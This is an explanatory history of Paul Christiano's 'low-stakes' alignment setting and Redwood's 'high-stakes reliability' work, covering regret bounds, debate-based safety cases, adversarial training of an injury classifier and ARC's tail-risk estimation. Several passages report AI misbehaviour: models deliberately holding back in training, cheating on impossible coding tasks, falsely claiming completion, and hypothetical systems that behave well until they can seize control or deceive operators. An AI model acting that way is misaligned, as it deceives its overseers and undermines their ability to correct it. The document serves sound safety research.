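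The narrower definition supports Christiano's optimism. If only irrecoverable failures count, a model does not have to learn the exact boundary of what people want. It can stay well away from anything irreversibly destructive. For example, a purchasing agent could avoid touching the software that retrains it and lose almost none of its usefulness. Christiano hoped that it would not be much harder for a model to do its task while keeping a wide margin around catastrophe, and that developers could train for that margin by identifying which models keep it and which would fail catastrophically in some case. He gave no proof of either claim, and complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with them.

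Yudkowsky disputed a closely related claim. He accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but he thought deference was an unnatural way for an intelligent system to think, so training on human-labelled examples would be very unlikely to find that core. If he is right, it is hard to instil the rule "do not break the training process", even though the rule is easy to state. Neither man had an experiment that could settle this.

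### Can an unreliable tester rule out catastrophe?

The second part of Christiano's hope requires a test for catastrophic behaviour, and he wanted an amplified AI system to run it. Another commenter objected that the plan guaranteed only that the tester would perform well on average. A tester could do well across many models and still miss the fault in the one model the developer was about to use.

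Christiano answered that the tester would examine that model over and over. If the tester fails 10 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the tests fail, but the model does not necessarily fail catastrophically on 10 per cent of its inputs. If the tests are independent, ten in a row would all miss an existing fault only once in ten billion cases. A missed fault does no damage during testing, so the developer can accept an error rate in the tester that would be intolerable in the model.

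The commenter pointed out that regret bounds do not guarantee independence. If the tester has so far made 1,000 fewer errors than its bound permits, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this and said the developer would then have to run the test 1,001 times, probably still a tiny fraction of the total training. This works only if the training process could find a model able to do the tester's job. If no such model can recognise the fault, all 1,001 tests will miss it. Christiano openly relied on this assumption and wanted to set up the testing so that each piece was "not too hard" for a model to learn.

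The commenter also asked what happens after release, when new kinds of input might trigger the remaining errors and human feedback might be far too slow for fast AI systems. Christiano agreed that a system could need more feedback at any time after deployment, and said this is true of any machine-learning system. Earlier in the exchange he had conceded that a deployed system might perform arbitrarily badly until its developer adds corrective data, which will generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure. His method therefore turns good average performance into protection against the worst case only if the testing succeeds before release.

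### Small errors with a common cause

A commenter on Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky objected to the whole idea of a separate safety margin, and could not see how such a margin fitted with using AI for something as large as helping to prevent nuclear war. Developers can split a large task into many small decisions and combine them, for instance by voting, so that a few random errors do no harm. But a system with a wrong model of the world is likely to make many of those decisions badly in the same way.

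Suppose a plan consists of 1,000 decisions and succeeds as long as no more than 50 are bad. If each decision independently has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, about ten will be bad, and the chance of more than 50 is negligible. Now suppose instead that the system has a 1 per cent chance of holding a false belief that spoils every decision. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the plan fails one time in a hundred. Voting among copies of the system does not help, because every copy holds the same belief.

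The commenter concluded that a system doing something important cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a bounded part of the job, because all of its reasoning bears on whether the plan succeeds. Christiano agreed. He wrote that the risk of catastrophic failure is an inevitable part of life, that nobody can isolate it, and that he "spoke carelessly". He had mainly meant an informal division into two guarantees, one of average performance and one that the system would never work against its operators' control.

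He was right to concede this, but the objection does not defeat his argument about retraining. A regret bound holds whether or not the errors share a cause. If the false belief shows up after the first 20 decisions and the developer corrects it, the plan still works. The correlated errors make it fail if the system makes all 1,000 decisions before anyone checks the results, or if the people checking share the false belief. Dividing a task into small decisions is therefore not enough to make it safe.

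### Is usefulness an average minus a penalty?

A further comment in the thread put the case against the two guarantees into mathematical form. Let π be the system's policy, which assigns probabilities to its possible actions for each observation, and let U be how useful that policy really is. Christiano's two guarantees amount to replacing U with

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

where o is an observation, a is an action and f scores how good that action is. E takes the average score over observations drawn from a fixed distribution p and actions drawn from the policy. The function c measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is on a given observation, and max picks out the worst observation of all. V is thus an average score minus a penalty for the single worst case. The commenter saw no good argument that, for any U, a developer could easily find p, f and c such that a policy with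 a high V would also be nearly as useful as possible.

Programming shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI system writes programs of 1,000 characters, one character at a time, and a single wrong character stops a program from working. System A has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting each character wrong. System B gets every character wrong on one kind of request, which makes up one in a thousand, and writes perfect programs for the rest. If f gives one point for each correct character, both systems average 0.999 per character, but only about 37 per cent of System A's programs work, compared with 99.9 per cent of System B's.

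The penalty does not correct this. A program that crashes is not a catastrophe, so c is zero for both systems and they get the same V. If the developer instead lets c be the probability of a wrong character, System A's penalty is 0.001 and System B's is 1, because System B is certain to be wrong on its one bad kind of request. System A then gets the higher V, even though it is much less useful.

The developer could avoid the problem by scoring whole programs, but the commenter expected it to return at the next level. A large piece of software contains many programs that have to work together, and each scored unit must stay short enough for someone to judge separately. Some values also depend on combinations of choices. If two copies of a system have to meet at one of two railway stations, either station is a good choice for each copy, but a score for one copy's choice alone cannot capture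 whether they meet.

Christiano replied that the natural way to score an action is by its marginal effect, the difference it makes given everything else. He acknowledged that this can leave a system stuck. If a prize requires three correct answers and the system gets none right, one correct answer earns nothing, so the system has no incentive to improve. His schemes left such cases to the overseer, who could reward the first correct answer in the expectation that the trained system would eventually get the other two. Similarly, an overseer could penalise the first wrong character in a program for the loss of the whole program. This is a reasonable answer to the programming example, but it assumes the overseer can work out what each action contributes, so it again relies on scalable oversight.

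He also thought the criticism mattered only in comparison with a rival way of building AI. An unaligned competitor would face similar difficulties, and he suspected that his method could keep up if the overseer could use whatever knowledge the competitor used for long-term planning. He set aside the demand that an AI be predictable enough to coordinate with its copies because he considered this, like playing chess well, a separate problem from alignment.

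His most important reply was that he had meant the catastrophe penalty to keep the "importance weights", which measure how much each decision matters, from becoming too large, not to correct the flaws of an average score. As in the bandit problems of 2016, a few enormous weights would make an ordinary regret bound useless. Removing the few decisions that could destroy everything keeps the remaining weights moderate, so a bound on total errors is informative again.

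The critic had shown that an average score minus a worst-case penalty is not a general measure of usefulness. Christiano did not claim that it was, and needed only the more limited claim that ordinary training can deal with what remains once no single decision can outweigh the rest. He admitted that avoiding catastrophes cannot keep the weights moderate in every case, and that he was leaving part of the work to "an AI that is trying to do the right thing". In 2021 he stopped trying to derive from catastrophe avoidance the condition that no single decision can outweigh the rest, and instead assumed it as the definition of a low-stakes setting.

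## What did Christiano's 2021 post on low-stakes alignment define and argue?

In April 2021 Christiano published the post that named the low-stakes setting and defined it mathematically. He was working on how to find a good objective for training AI systems, and had set aside the problem of making trained systems pursue it robustly. These two problems roughly correspond to outer and inner alignment. But he worried that "find a good objective" was too vague a goal for research, and possibly a confused one, so he replaced it with the more precise problem of aligning a system on the assumption that no small number of its decisions matters much.

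The post matched the kind of work Christiano wanted to do at the time. In *AMA*, an online question session held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, he said that he had left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions about alignment, and that he liked well-posed problems.

### The definition

Informally, a situation is low-stakes if only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than one round of data collection and retraining. Christiano wrote that this requires all the world's AI systems together to be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from people. If they try, developers can keep retraining them, so their behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens.

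The formal version describes a system that receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces an output for each, y[1] to y[T]. It uses three further quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility, a measure of how well everything turns out, if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs at the same step.
- k is the retraining latency. The developer can train the system on all the data up to step t before it has to make the decision at step t + k.

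The goal is a total utility within a constant multiple of ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve, where ρk is the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining. Christiano called this goal low-stakes because the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

Suppose that each decision is worth 1 unit, ρ is 1, k is 100 and the hidden constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the permitted loss is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 10 per cent of the total. Over 100 million decisions, it is a million units, or 1 per cent. The permitted loss grows with the square root of T while the total value grows with T, so the system's early mistakes matter less as T increases.

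Now suppose that a single decision can lose a million units. Over a million decisions, the bound permits a loss of 100 billion units, which is 100,000 times the total value, so it rules out nothing. A longer deployment would in principle help, but the permitted loss would fall to 1 per cent of the total only after 10^20 decisions, which would take a system making a million decisions a second about three million years. Even that is too optimistic if one decision can end everything, because a longer deployment then has more to lose. In that case ρ rises in proportion to T, and the permitted share of the total grows with every additional decision.

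U assumes aligned behaviour after step t, which is the least obvious part of the definition. In the undated personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, a later reader wonders why Christiano did not simply measure the harm each action causes. One advantage of his choice is that it counts against each decision the harm that even an aligned successor could not undo, which ordinary online regret barely captures.

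The same notes describe a harder case, in which a catastrophe requires 100 preconditions, none of them harmful in itself. By Christiano's formula, the first 99 lose no value, because an aligned system would never complete the set, and the hundredth loses all of it. That makes ρ enormous, so the situation is not low-stakes even though the catastrophe takes 100 actions. Counting the bad actions needed could give the opposite answer. The formula's greater caution is justified here, because even training the system on U itself would give it no reason to avoid the first 99 steps.

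### Why a good objective would be enough

Christiano mainly argued that a developer who could compute U exactly would achieve the low-stakes goal just by continuing to train the system on its own decisions. Only two of the three steps in his argument are proofs.

The first step breaks the total loss into separate losses for each decision. Let y\*[t] be the aligned output at step t. The value of behaving well throughout is U[1](y\*[1]), and the value the system actually achieves is U[T](y[T]). Because U assumes alignment afterwards, U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y\*[t+1]): in both cases the system does what it really did up to step t and is aligned from then on. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, which leaves

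U[1](y\*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = the sum over all t of (U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

For example, suppose that aligned behaviour throughout would be worth 100. After the system's first output, the best it can still achieve is 98, after the second 97, and after the third 97 again. The three outputs therefore lose 2, 1 and 0, for a total loss of 3. This replaces a comparison between two whole histories with a series of comparisons between single outputs, the form that online learning theory deals with.

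The second step applies a known regret bound. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example, or small batch of examples, in the direction that would have reduced its loss. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with no separate hollows to get stuck in, the regret over T decisions against any fixed model grows only with √T. The square root comes from choosing a step size, η, that balances two sources of regret. Learning slowly adds about 1/η in total, while overreacting to individual examples adds about ηT. When η is 1/√T, each source adds about √T. Over 10,000 decisions, for example, η is 0.01 and each source adds about 100.

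Christiano worked this out only for k = 1 and thought longer delays were basically the same. He was right for convex losses, but a tighter bound is possible. A developer can run k learners in turn, so that each learns from its last decision before making its next. Each learner makes T/k decisions with a regret of about ρ√(T/k), so their total regret is about ρ√(kT), which is smaller than Christiano's bound of ρk√T. The purchasing agent described earlier answers 10,000 questions a week, loses at most £200 on each, and is retrained weekly. Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound for a year is £1.4 billion, which is more than the £104 million the agent could lose if every answer were bad. The tighter bound is about £14 million.

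The proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano gave two reasons to expect similar behaviour from them anyway. First, if training failed to find the best model, that would hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Second, any satisfactory alignment method must already come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and a regret bound needs little more than that. He knew of no experiments that contradicted this expectation and said he would revise it if some did.

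One commenter doubted the first reason. If a company would otherwise have left a decision to people, and they would have made it better than the best model that training can find, then low regret against that model is not very reassuring. This is a fair objection to using the bound to justify deploying a system, but a weaker one against Christiano's aim of matching the unaligned systems that a competitor might build.

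Two smaller gaps remain. First, a standard regret bound compares the system with one fixed model, whereas Christiano's aligned model changes as the system becomes more capable. He thought that similar methods could handle this, or that it would be enough to compare the system with the most capable aligned model at the end of training. Second, nobody can compute U, since the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He proposed accepting a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know when they judge it. As he intended, this leaves most of the difficulty in the objective.

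### Why not call it outer alignment?

Christiano found "outer" and "inner" useful as intuitive labels but too loose for dividing up research, and he gave two examples of how they could have misled him. If he had assumed that models generalise correctly whenever their objective is good, he might have neglected how they generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions people cannot, which he saw as a core part of the problem. If he had assumed that models "try" to achieve a low training loss, he might have relied on rewarding them for very long-term predictions, which he considered basically a dead end.

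Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, questioned this in the comments while preparing a summary for his newsletter on alignment research. He liked the low-stakes assumption but thought others were about as clean, such as assuming that the system is trying to optimise the true reward. Christiano replied that it was unclear what this would mean when several versions of the reward fit the training examples but differ on new ones. He also worried that assuming optimal behaviour would hide issues such as how much data a method needs.

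More generally, Christiano argued that the low-stakes assumption describes the problem a developer faces, while Shah's alternative describes the system the developer is supposed to build. The assumption does not excuse a training method that itself raises the stakes. Christiano conceded that the separation was imperfect, because U depends partly on the training procedure. Shah accepted the argument and rewrote his published opinion to say that an assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly than one about the AI system.

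Christiano repeated the point to Filan in December 2021. He said that a researcher who assumes part of the algorithm will work is relying on a "magical ingredient" and will drift towards solutions that depend mostly on it. He also compared three ways of dividing alignment: outer versus inner, behaviour on familiar versus unfamiliar inputs, and average performance versus fast catastrophes. He thought the three divisions roughly matched, but he did not expect the techniques that eventually solve alignment to follow any of them. He preferred the low-stakes version mainly because it was the clearest statement of a problem.

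Christiano also argued that the low-stakes problem was a safe place to start. It is certainly no harder than the full problem, so anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck anyway. He expected a solution to help with the rest of the problem too, because a good objective probably requires some way of "knowing what the model knows", which would also be useful against a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm.

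Christiano called the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and wrote that he did not quite know how to formulate it, even though his 2016 model had formally defined catastrophes. That model left the hardest part to an oracle that recognises them. By December he was describing the problem much as he had in 2016. Assuming the developer can detect a catastrophe if one occurs, the task is to build a system that never causes one, even on unfamiliar inputs or through very rare failures.

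Christiano gave Filan the example of a system that works well but decides, once in every quadrillion decisions, to start killing people. Tests of average performance would not find this fault, since even a test of a billion decisions would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. Yet in the same interview he imagined a future with 100 billion AI systems. If each made one decision a second, together they would make a quadrillion in less than three hours. He preferred to treat such rare failures together with distributional shift, since in both cases something comes up in use that never came up in training.

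Another commenter noticed that the low-stakes setting removes part of the generalisation problem and shifts the rest to the training signal. The model can adapt to new situations gradually and safely, but the signal has to be right in each of them.

### Decline in small steps

Many fears about AI concern sudden, irreversible acts, which the low-stakes setting excludes by assumption. Christiano argued that the setting does not thereby dismiss the main danger. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even in that world, he wrote, the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing.

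If each decision permanently destroys 0.1% of what people value, no single decision matters much, but a thousand of them together destroy everything. Retraining could stop the decline after the first few decisions if the training signal reflected the harm. The remaining danger in the low-stakes setting is that the signal doesn't reflect it, and Christiano wanted to isolate this problem.

Christiano does not seem to have made this argument just to defend a convenient assumption. When someone in the question session asked why humanity would have gone extinct if AI had caused it, he described a gradual decline. In his scenario, people would not even be following best practice, and everyone would be complaining that things were going wrong. The problems would be fairly obvious, but not enough for institutions to respond intelligently.

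In the interview with Filan, he compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. He expected this kind of drift because he did not expect people to resist very hard. If they did, he thought the result might look more like violent conflict. Once AI systems greatly outnumber people and do nearly all the important work, they could prevent people from giving that work to anyone else. Each early decision is low-stakes because people can still reverse it, but together these decisions may leave people unable to reverse later ones.

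Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* also describes two routes to disaster. In one, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and gradually loses what it cannot. In the other, systems that seek influence cause a more sudden breakdown. This closely resembles the 2021 distinction, and Christiano may well have had the same contrast in mind. But neither the 2021 post nor Shah's summary mentions the essay, so they do not establish that the distinction came from it.

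### A deployment designed to be low-stakes

Shah's summary presented the low-stakes assumption as something nobody expected to be true in practice. The assumption was meant to create an easier problem whose solution might help with the real one. BlueDot Impact's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2024) is an audio version of the post for a course on AI safety. The next researchers to build on the idea in detail treated the assumption as something a developer could make true.

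In their 2025 paper, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their argument relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the debate, and the winner gets the reward, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy. They concede that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Among other things, it assumes that the model does not deliberately hold back during training, which they do not know how to guarantee.

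They quote Christiano's definition with ρ and k and then adapt it to an imperfect training signal. If a share ε′ of the system's outputs is still wrong after debate training, their bound on the total loss is

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term is Christiano's. The second is new and grows as fast as the total value, so its share does not shrink over time. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ at 1 per cent, the permitted loss is 11 per cent of the total after a million decisions and 2 per cent after 100 million, but it never falls below 1 per cent. Christiano's bound describes a system that eventually learns from all its mistakes, while the new bound allows for mistakes that the system keeps making because its judges cannot see them.

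Most of the burden therefore falls on the deployment, which has to tolerate those remaining errors. The paper sets several conditions:

- The system handles conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, and none that turn on value judgements, because people are probably less biased about the former.
- One copy of the system only answers questions and cannot run code. The other does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper.
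- A further round of debates checks each paper, and the developers use it only if it passes every time.
- The developers reset the datacentre after each run, so that errors in one run cannot build on errors in another.
- Training continues throughout, and the system cannot interfere with it.
- The system is not extremely superhuman.

Details such as the reset matter a great deal. The agent from the start of this history makes ten bad decisions in each run, and an unacceptable outcome requires 500. If its errors could accumulate from run to run, it would reach 500 after 50 runs with no change in its error rate. Buhl and colleagues also point out that continued training may make the system more capable, which could reduce the number of bad actions it needs to cause an unacceptable outcome.

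Their condition is narrower than Christiano's, which applied to all the AI systems in the world. It covers one deployment inside one company and does not protect anyone from what other developers do, but somebody could check whether it holds. They count bad actions, while Christiano measured the largest loss from a single decision, so the two tests can disagree in cases like the 100 preconditions. Because they assume the worst about every remaining error, they do not need to know which errors the judges will miss.

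Such a check would have to continue for as long as the system is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from the practice of older safety-critical industries, which maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers more often write one to justify a finished system. The criticism is especially relevant to a claim of low stakes, because wider access or less frequent retraining can invalidate it.

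### Is the low-stakes problem mostly solved?

A reader who liked Christiano's post later commented that they now saw much more evidence that the low-stakes problem was quite easy, and thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on it. Since Christiano had used low-stakes alignment as a precise version of outer alignment, the reader concluded that outer alignment was mostly solved too. The reader did not expect anything close to a formal proof, because of edge cases.

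Part of this is plausible. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) agree that AI models already do well at some tasks that lack clear success criteria but that people can judge reliably, such as writing. They are also less worried about the shift from training to deployment, partly because developers can keep training on data from actual use. Both points support Christiano's argument about retraining. His low-stakes problem may well be close to solved where people can recognise good work.

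The claim fails for work that people judge badly in systematic ways, and Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress on training AI systems to do such work reliably. Errors are common even where they are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 per cent of cases. Newer models have replaced both, and impossible tasks are a deliberately extreme test, but a sound training signal should remove failures of this kind.

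Research on better training signals has made some progress. Buhl and colleagues had relied on a then-unpublished form of debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presented the following month. It addresses arguments that contain an error neither debater can feasibly find. One system breaks a question into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on debate as a way to train models with feedback from other AI systems. It leaves tasks with no automatic measure of success to future work, although better oversight would be most valuable for those tasks. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Some laboratories may use them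 without documenting it, but the lack of documented cases suggests that the problem is not solved.

In 2025, Buhl and colleagues treated alignment research by an early, very capable system as plausibly low-stakes. Bowkis and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares three authors with the earlier one, also raise a difficulty for this use. Researchers combine the system's answers into an overall assessment of whether the next system is safe, and then decide whether to release it. If ten studies all seem to show that the next system is safe but share one false assumption, they can all be wrong, and nobody may notice until the system is in use. The decision to release the next system may not be reversible, even though each study was low-stakes when the AI system produced it.

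## How did "high-stakes" become the name of the other half?

In April 2021 Christiano had an exact definition of the low-stakes half of alignment but only a working title, "handling catastrophes", for the other half. The name "high-stakes" came from Redwood Research, which began an experiment on avoiding catastrophic behaviour that August. Christiano had suggested the project and sat on Redwood's board.

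Redwood at first described its work in the older terms of average-case and worst-case performance. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, compared the work to an existing method of training models on human feedback, "but for worst-case performance rather than average case". Christiano, in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, described two "big drivers" of alignment risk. The first is that an AI system may be too clever for people to evaluate what it does, and the second is that it may behave well in training and then do something terrible when it has a real opportunity. He spent most of his time on the first problem and saw Redwood's project as a start on the second.

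The new name appeared in May 2022, when Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. The paper defines high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while a system is in use. It cites an older post by Christiano on worst-case guarantees, but not his post on low-stakes alignment.

When Ziegler discussed the paper with Filan that August, he said that alignment is hard for two main reasons: oversight is difficult, and many real problems have very high stakes. He called this breakdown "basically due to Paul Christiano" and cited the low-stakes post as a place where Christiano sets it out. This is the best evidence that Redwood's "high-stakes" began as the counterpart of Christiano's "low-stakes".

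Ziegler separated the two problems mainly because a perfect judge may be too expensive to consult once the system is in use. He put deceptive systems mostly under "high-stakes-ness", turning Christiano's adjective for a situation into a noun for a class of failures. Filan asked whether everything would be fine, by construction, if developers solved both problems. Ziegler said that was the hope, at least for alignment.

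### A story in which nobody may get hurt

In Redwood's experiment, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth that did not introduce a physical injury to any character. The injury stood in for a catastrophe. Such injuries are harmless to study and most people can recognise them, but no simple program can check for them. Ziegler told Filan that the lack of a simple automatic check made the task more realistic, because researchers will eventually face catastrophes that they cannot define in code. With an automatic checker, they might also be tempted to run far more checks than would be practical with human judges.

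A generator proposed sentences, and a smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely each one was to contain an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold, and the generator tried again. Shlegeris had described a second stage, in which Redwood would train the generator to avoid injuries without a filter, but the 2022 paper covers only the filter.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled, then tried to improve it by adversarial training, as Christiano had proposed in 2016. Christiano had imagined a second AI system as the adversary. Redwood tried to train one without success and relied mostly on people, in three rounds:

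- Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury but got a low score from the classifier. This added 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904.

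Each time, Ziegler and colleagues removed the same number of ordinary snippets from the training data, so that any improvement would come from the kind of example, not the quantity.

They also set the classifier's threshold as strictly as they could while people comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences still had almost no preference between them. The classifier then rejected any sentence it rated as having more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of involving injury, which ruled out more than half of what the generator proposed.

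### More time to find a failure, but no fewer failures

The paper compares the classifier before and after the three rounds. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Quality of filtered sentences (50% means no loss) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
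| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to break the classifier. The abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* on the NeurIPS website instead says that the time needed without the tool tripled. The table gives a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5, so the data do not clearly rule out a tripling.

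Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary inputs. Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two, and one of the intermediate versions missed three. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about one in 10,000 injuries to one in 340, so the training could have halved or doubled the rate without the test detecting the change.

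Most of the reliability on ordinary inputs came from the strict threshold, which worked just as well before the adversarial training. That is useful for storytelling, where caution does little harm because if the classifier rejects one sentence, plenty of others would continue the story about as well. Ziegler accepted Filan's point that a game of Go offers far fewer good alternatives, and guessed that the same caution would make a system noticeably worse at such a task.

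A rate of two misses in 100,033 snippets would mean about 2,000 missed injuries in 100 million. Christiano had described the aim as something like 10 to 30 nines of reliability, where ten nines means one failure in ten billion. Nobody could confirm even ten nines by random testing. By Redwood's figures, labelling 30,000 examples cost about $10,000, so labelling ten billion would cost more than $3 billion and, at ten nines, turn up one failure on average.

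This is why Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long people took to find a failure. Ziegler told Filan that the two measurements loosely match two ways a system with a hidden goal might fail, either in conditions unlike its training or very rarely in familiar ones.

The time it takes to find a failure is a poor substitute for a failure rate, however, because it depends on who is looking and how. Ziegler thought the contractors had used only a handful of strategies and others would almost certainly work. The ordinary test was also narrow, because Redwood had chosen the generator's training stories in alphabetical order and most happened to be about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler conceded that the test might cover only a particular kind of injury.

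A commenter on Redwood's announcement of the paper had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make it impossible for an unassisted person to find a failure. The commenter also suspected that the first doubling is much easier than later ones. Eighteen more doublings from 26 minutes would bring the time to about 13 years of continuous work. A team member replied that the classifier was already robust by ordinary machine learning standards, and that Redwood had made more progress on attacking models than on defending them.

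### Redwood's later verdict

In the interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He was blunter a month later, in a reassessment published on 17 September. Writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he said that the project had fallen well short of its target and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. Redwood added a note to the announcement saying so.

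The reassessment reports that a colleague used the rewriting tool to build a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Finding it took about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. The reassessment also reports that the classifier had barely learned from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary 50 per cent cut-off, it classified more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although contractors had labelled about two-thirds of them injurious.

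Ziegler thought mistakes in the project could explain the weak results, so he did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. Redwood had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, which left few blatant ones in the training data. Redwood had also updated the model only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

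His most important criticism was of the task itself. A classifier could fail because it didn't understand a sentence, which shows a lack of ability, not bad intent. In the terms Christiano had used in 2018, these failures were benign, while Redwood most wanted to prevent malign ones. Christiano had pointed out the same gap when he endorsed the project, though he thought it made the work about half as useful, not a hundredth.

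Redwood had noticed the problem early. In 2021, Shlegeris did not count a missed injury as a failure if the generator also seemed not to understand that anyone had been hurt. The paper's definition counts as a failure any injurious snippet that the classifier accepts. This definition is easier to apply, but it makes the failure count depend more on a small model's reading comprehension.

Ziegler wanted future experiments to use catastrophes that a model could hardly cause by accident, such as breaking into the data centre it runs in and showing its operators false information. A system should be able to avoid such an act simply by not attempting it. He also wanted a narrow definition of catastrophe, with a wider safety margin around it during training. Christiano had hoped for the same kind of margin in his dispute with Yudkowsky. The injury project did not test it, because Redwood used the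 wide definition for both training and testing. The team moved to simpler tasks that a program could check, and by 2023 Redwood's main interest had shifted to AI control.

### From a kind of situation to a standard for a model

Christiano's "low-stakes" is an assumption about the world, and whether it holds doesn't depend on how good the model is, whereas Redwood's "high-stakes reliability" is a standard for the model itself. Ziegler and colleagues also define a high-stakes setting, as one with a measure of average performance and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid. But the researcher chooses what counts as catastrophic, and the definition does not include how quickly the developer could correct a failure.

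This change made the injury experiment possible. A program that continues fan fiction is about as low-stakes, in Christiano's sense, as a deployment can be. If it writes an unwanted injury, someone can delete the sentence and retrain the model. Redwood could still use it to study high-stakes reliability, because the experiment tested whether a model could follow an absolute rule, and breaking that rule did not have to cause harm.

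The two terms also aren't opposites. A low-stakes problem removes the danger of sudden catastrophe but leaves oversight difficult. Redwood's high-stakes problem keeps that danger and assumes that, during training, people can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example. This assumption is almost the same as the oracle in Christiano's 2016 model.

A system that could do irreparable damage in ways nobody recognises falls outside both simplified problems. In its announcement, Redwood made the working assumption that techniques for the two easier problems could be combined to reduce the risk in the full one. Combining them is harder than it sounds, because even a perfectly reliable classifier will miss any kind of catastrophe that the people labelling its training data miss.

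Redwood's version still improved on a working title, because Ziegler and colleagues gave researchers a task, a definition of failure and numbers to compare, although the numbers were only proxies for a failure rate too low to observe.

### Estimating failures that nobody can find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation that Christiano was running at the time of Redwood's experiment, has since tried to calculate that rate directly. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which dates from about 2024, considers a powerful engineering assistant, M, that receives a project description, x, and suggests an action, M(x). A detector, C, outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 if not. If D is the distribution of project descriptions, the quantity to estimate is

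P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

It is the probability that the assistant suggests something catastrophic on a randomly chosen project. "Tail risk" means the risk from events this far out in the tail of a distribution.

ARC again assumes that developers can use the detector in training but cannot practically run it on everything the system produces later. Its idea of a catastrophe is much narrower than Christiano's in 2016. ARC calls a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example of a catastrophe.

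Adversarial training requires somebody to find an input that makes the system fail, but ARC wants to estimate the probability of failure even when nobody can find such an input. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 separate warning signs appear together in an action, and an analysis of the network shows that each sign appears once in 100 cases. If the signs are independent, the probability of all 20 is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No feasible amount of testing would produce such a case, but its probability can still be estimated from the structure of the network.

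The estimate assumes that the 20 signs are independent. If they always appear together, the true probability is one in 100, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10^38. A useful method has to find which parts of a network depend on each other.

ARC's illustrative approach works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with a description of the likely inputs, approximates the values the first layer will produce, uses those to approximate the second layer's values, and continues until it reaches the detector's output. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their results. Its example is a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but the layer-by-layer method treats them as separate coin tosses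 and estimates a 50 per cent chance of agreement.

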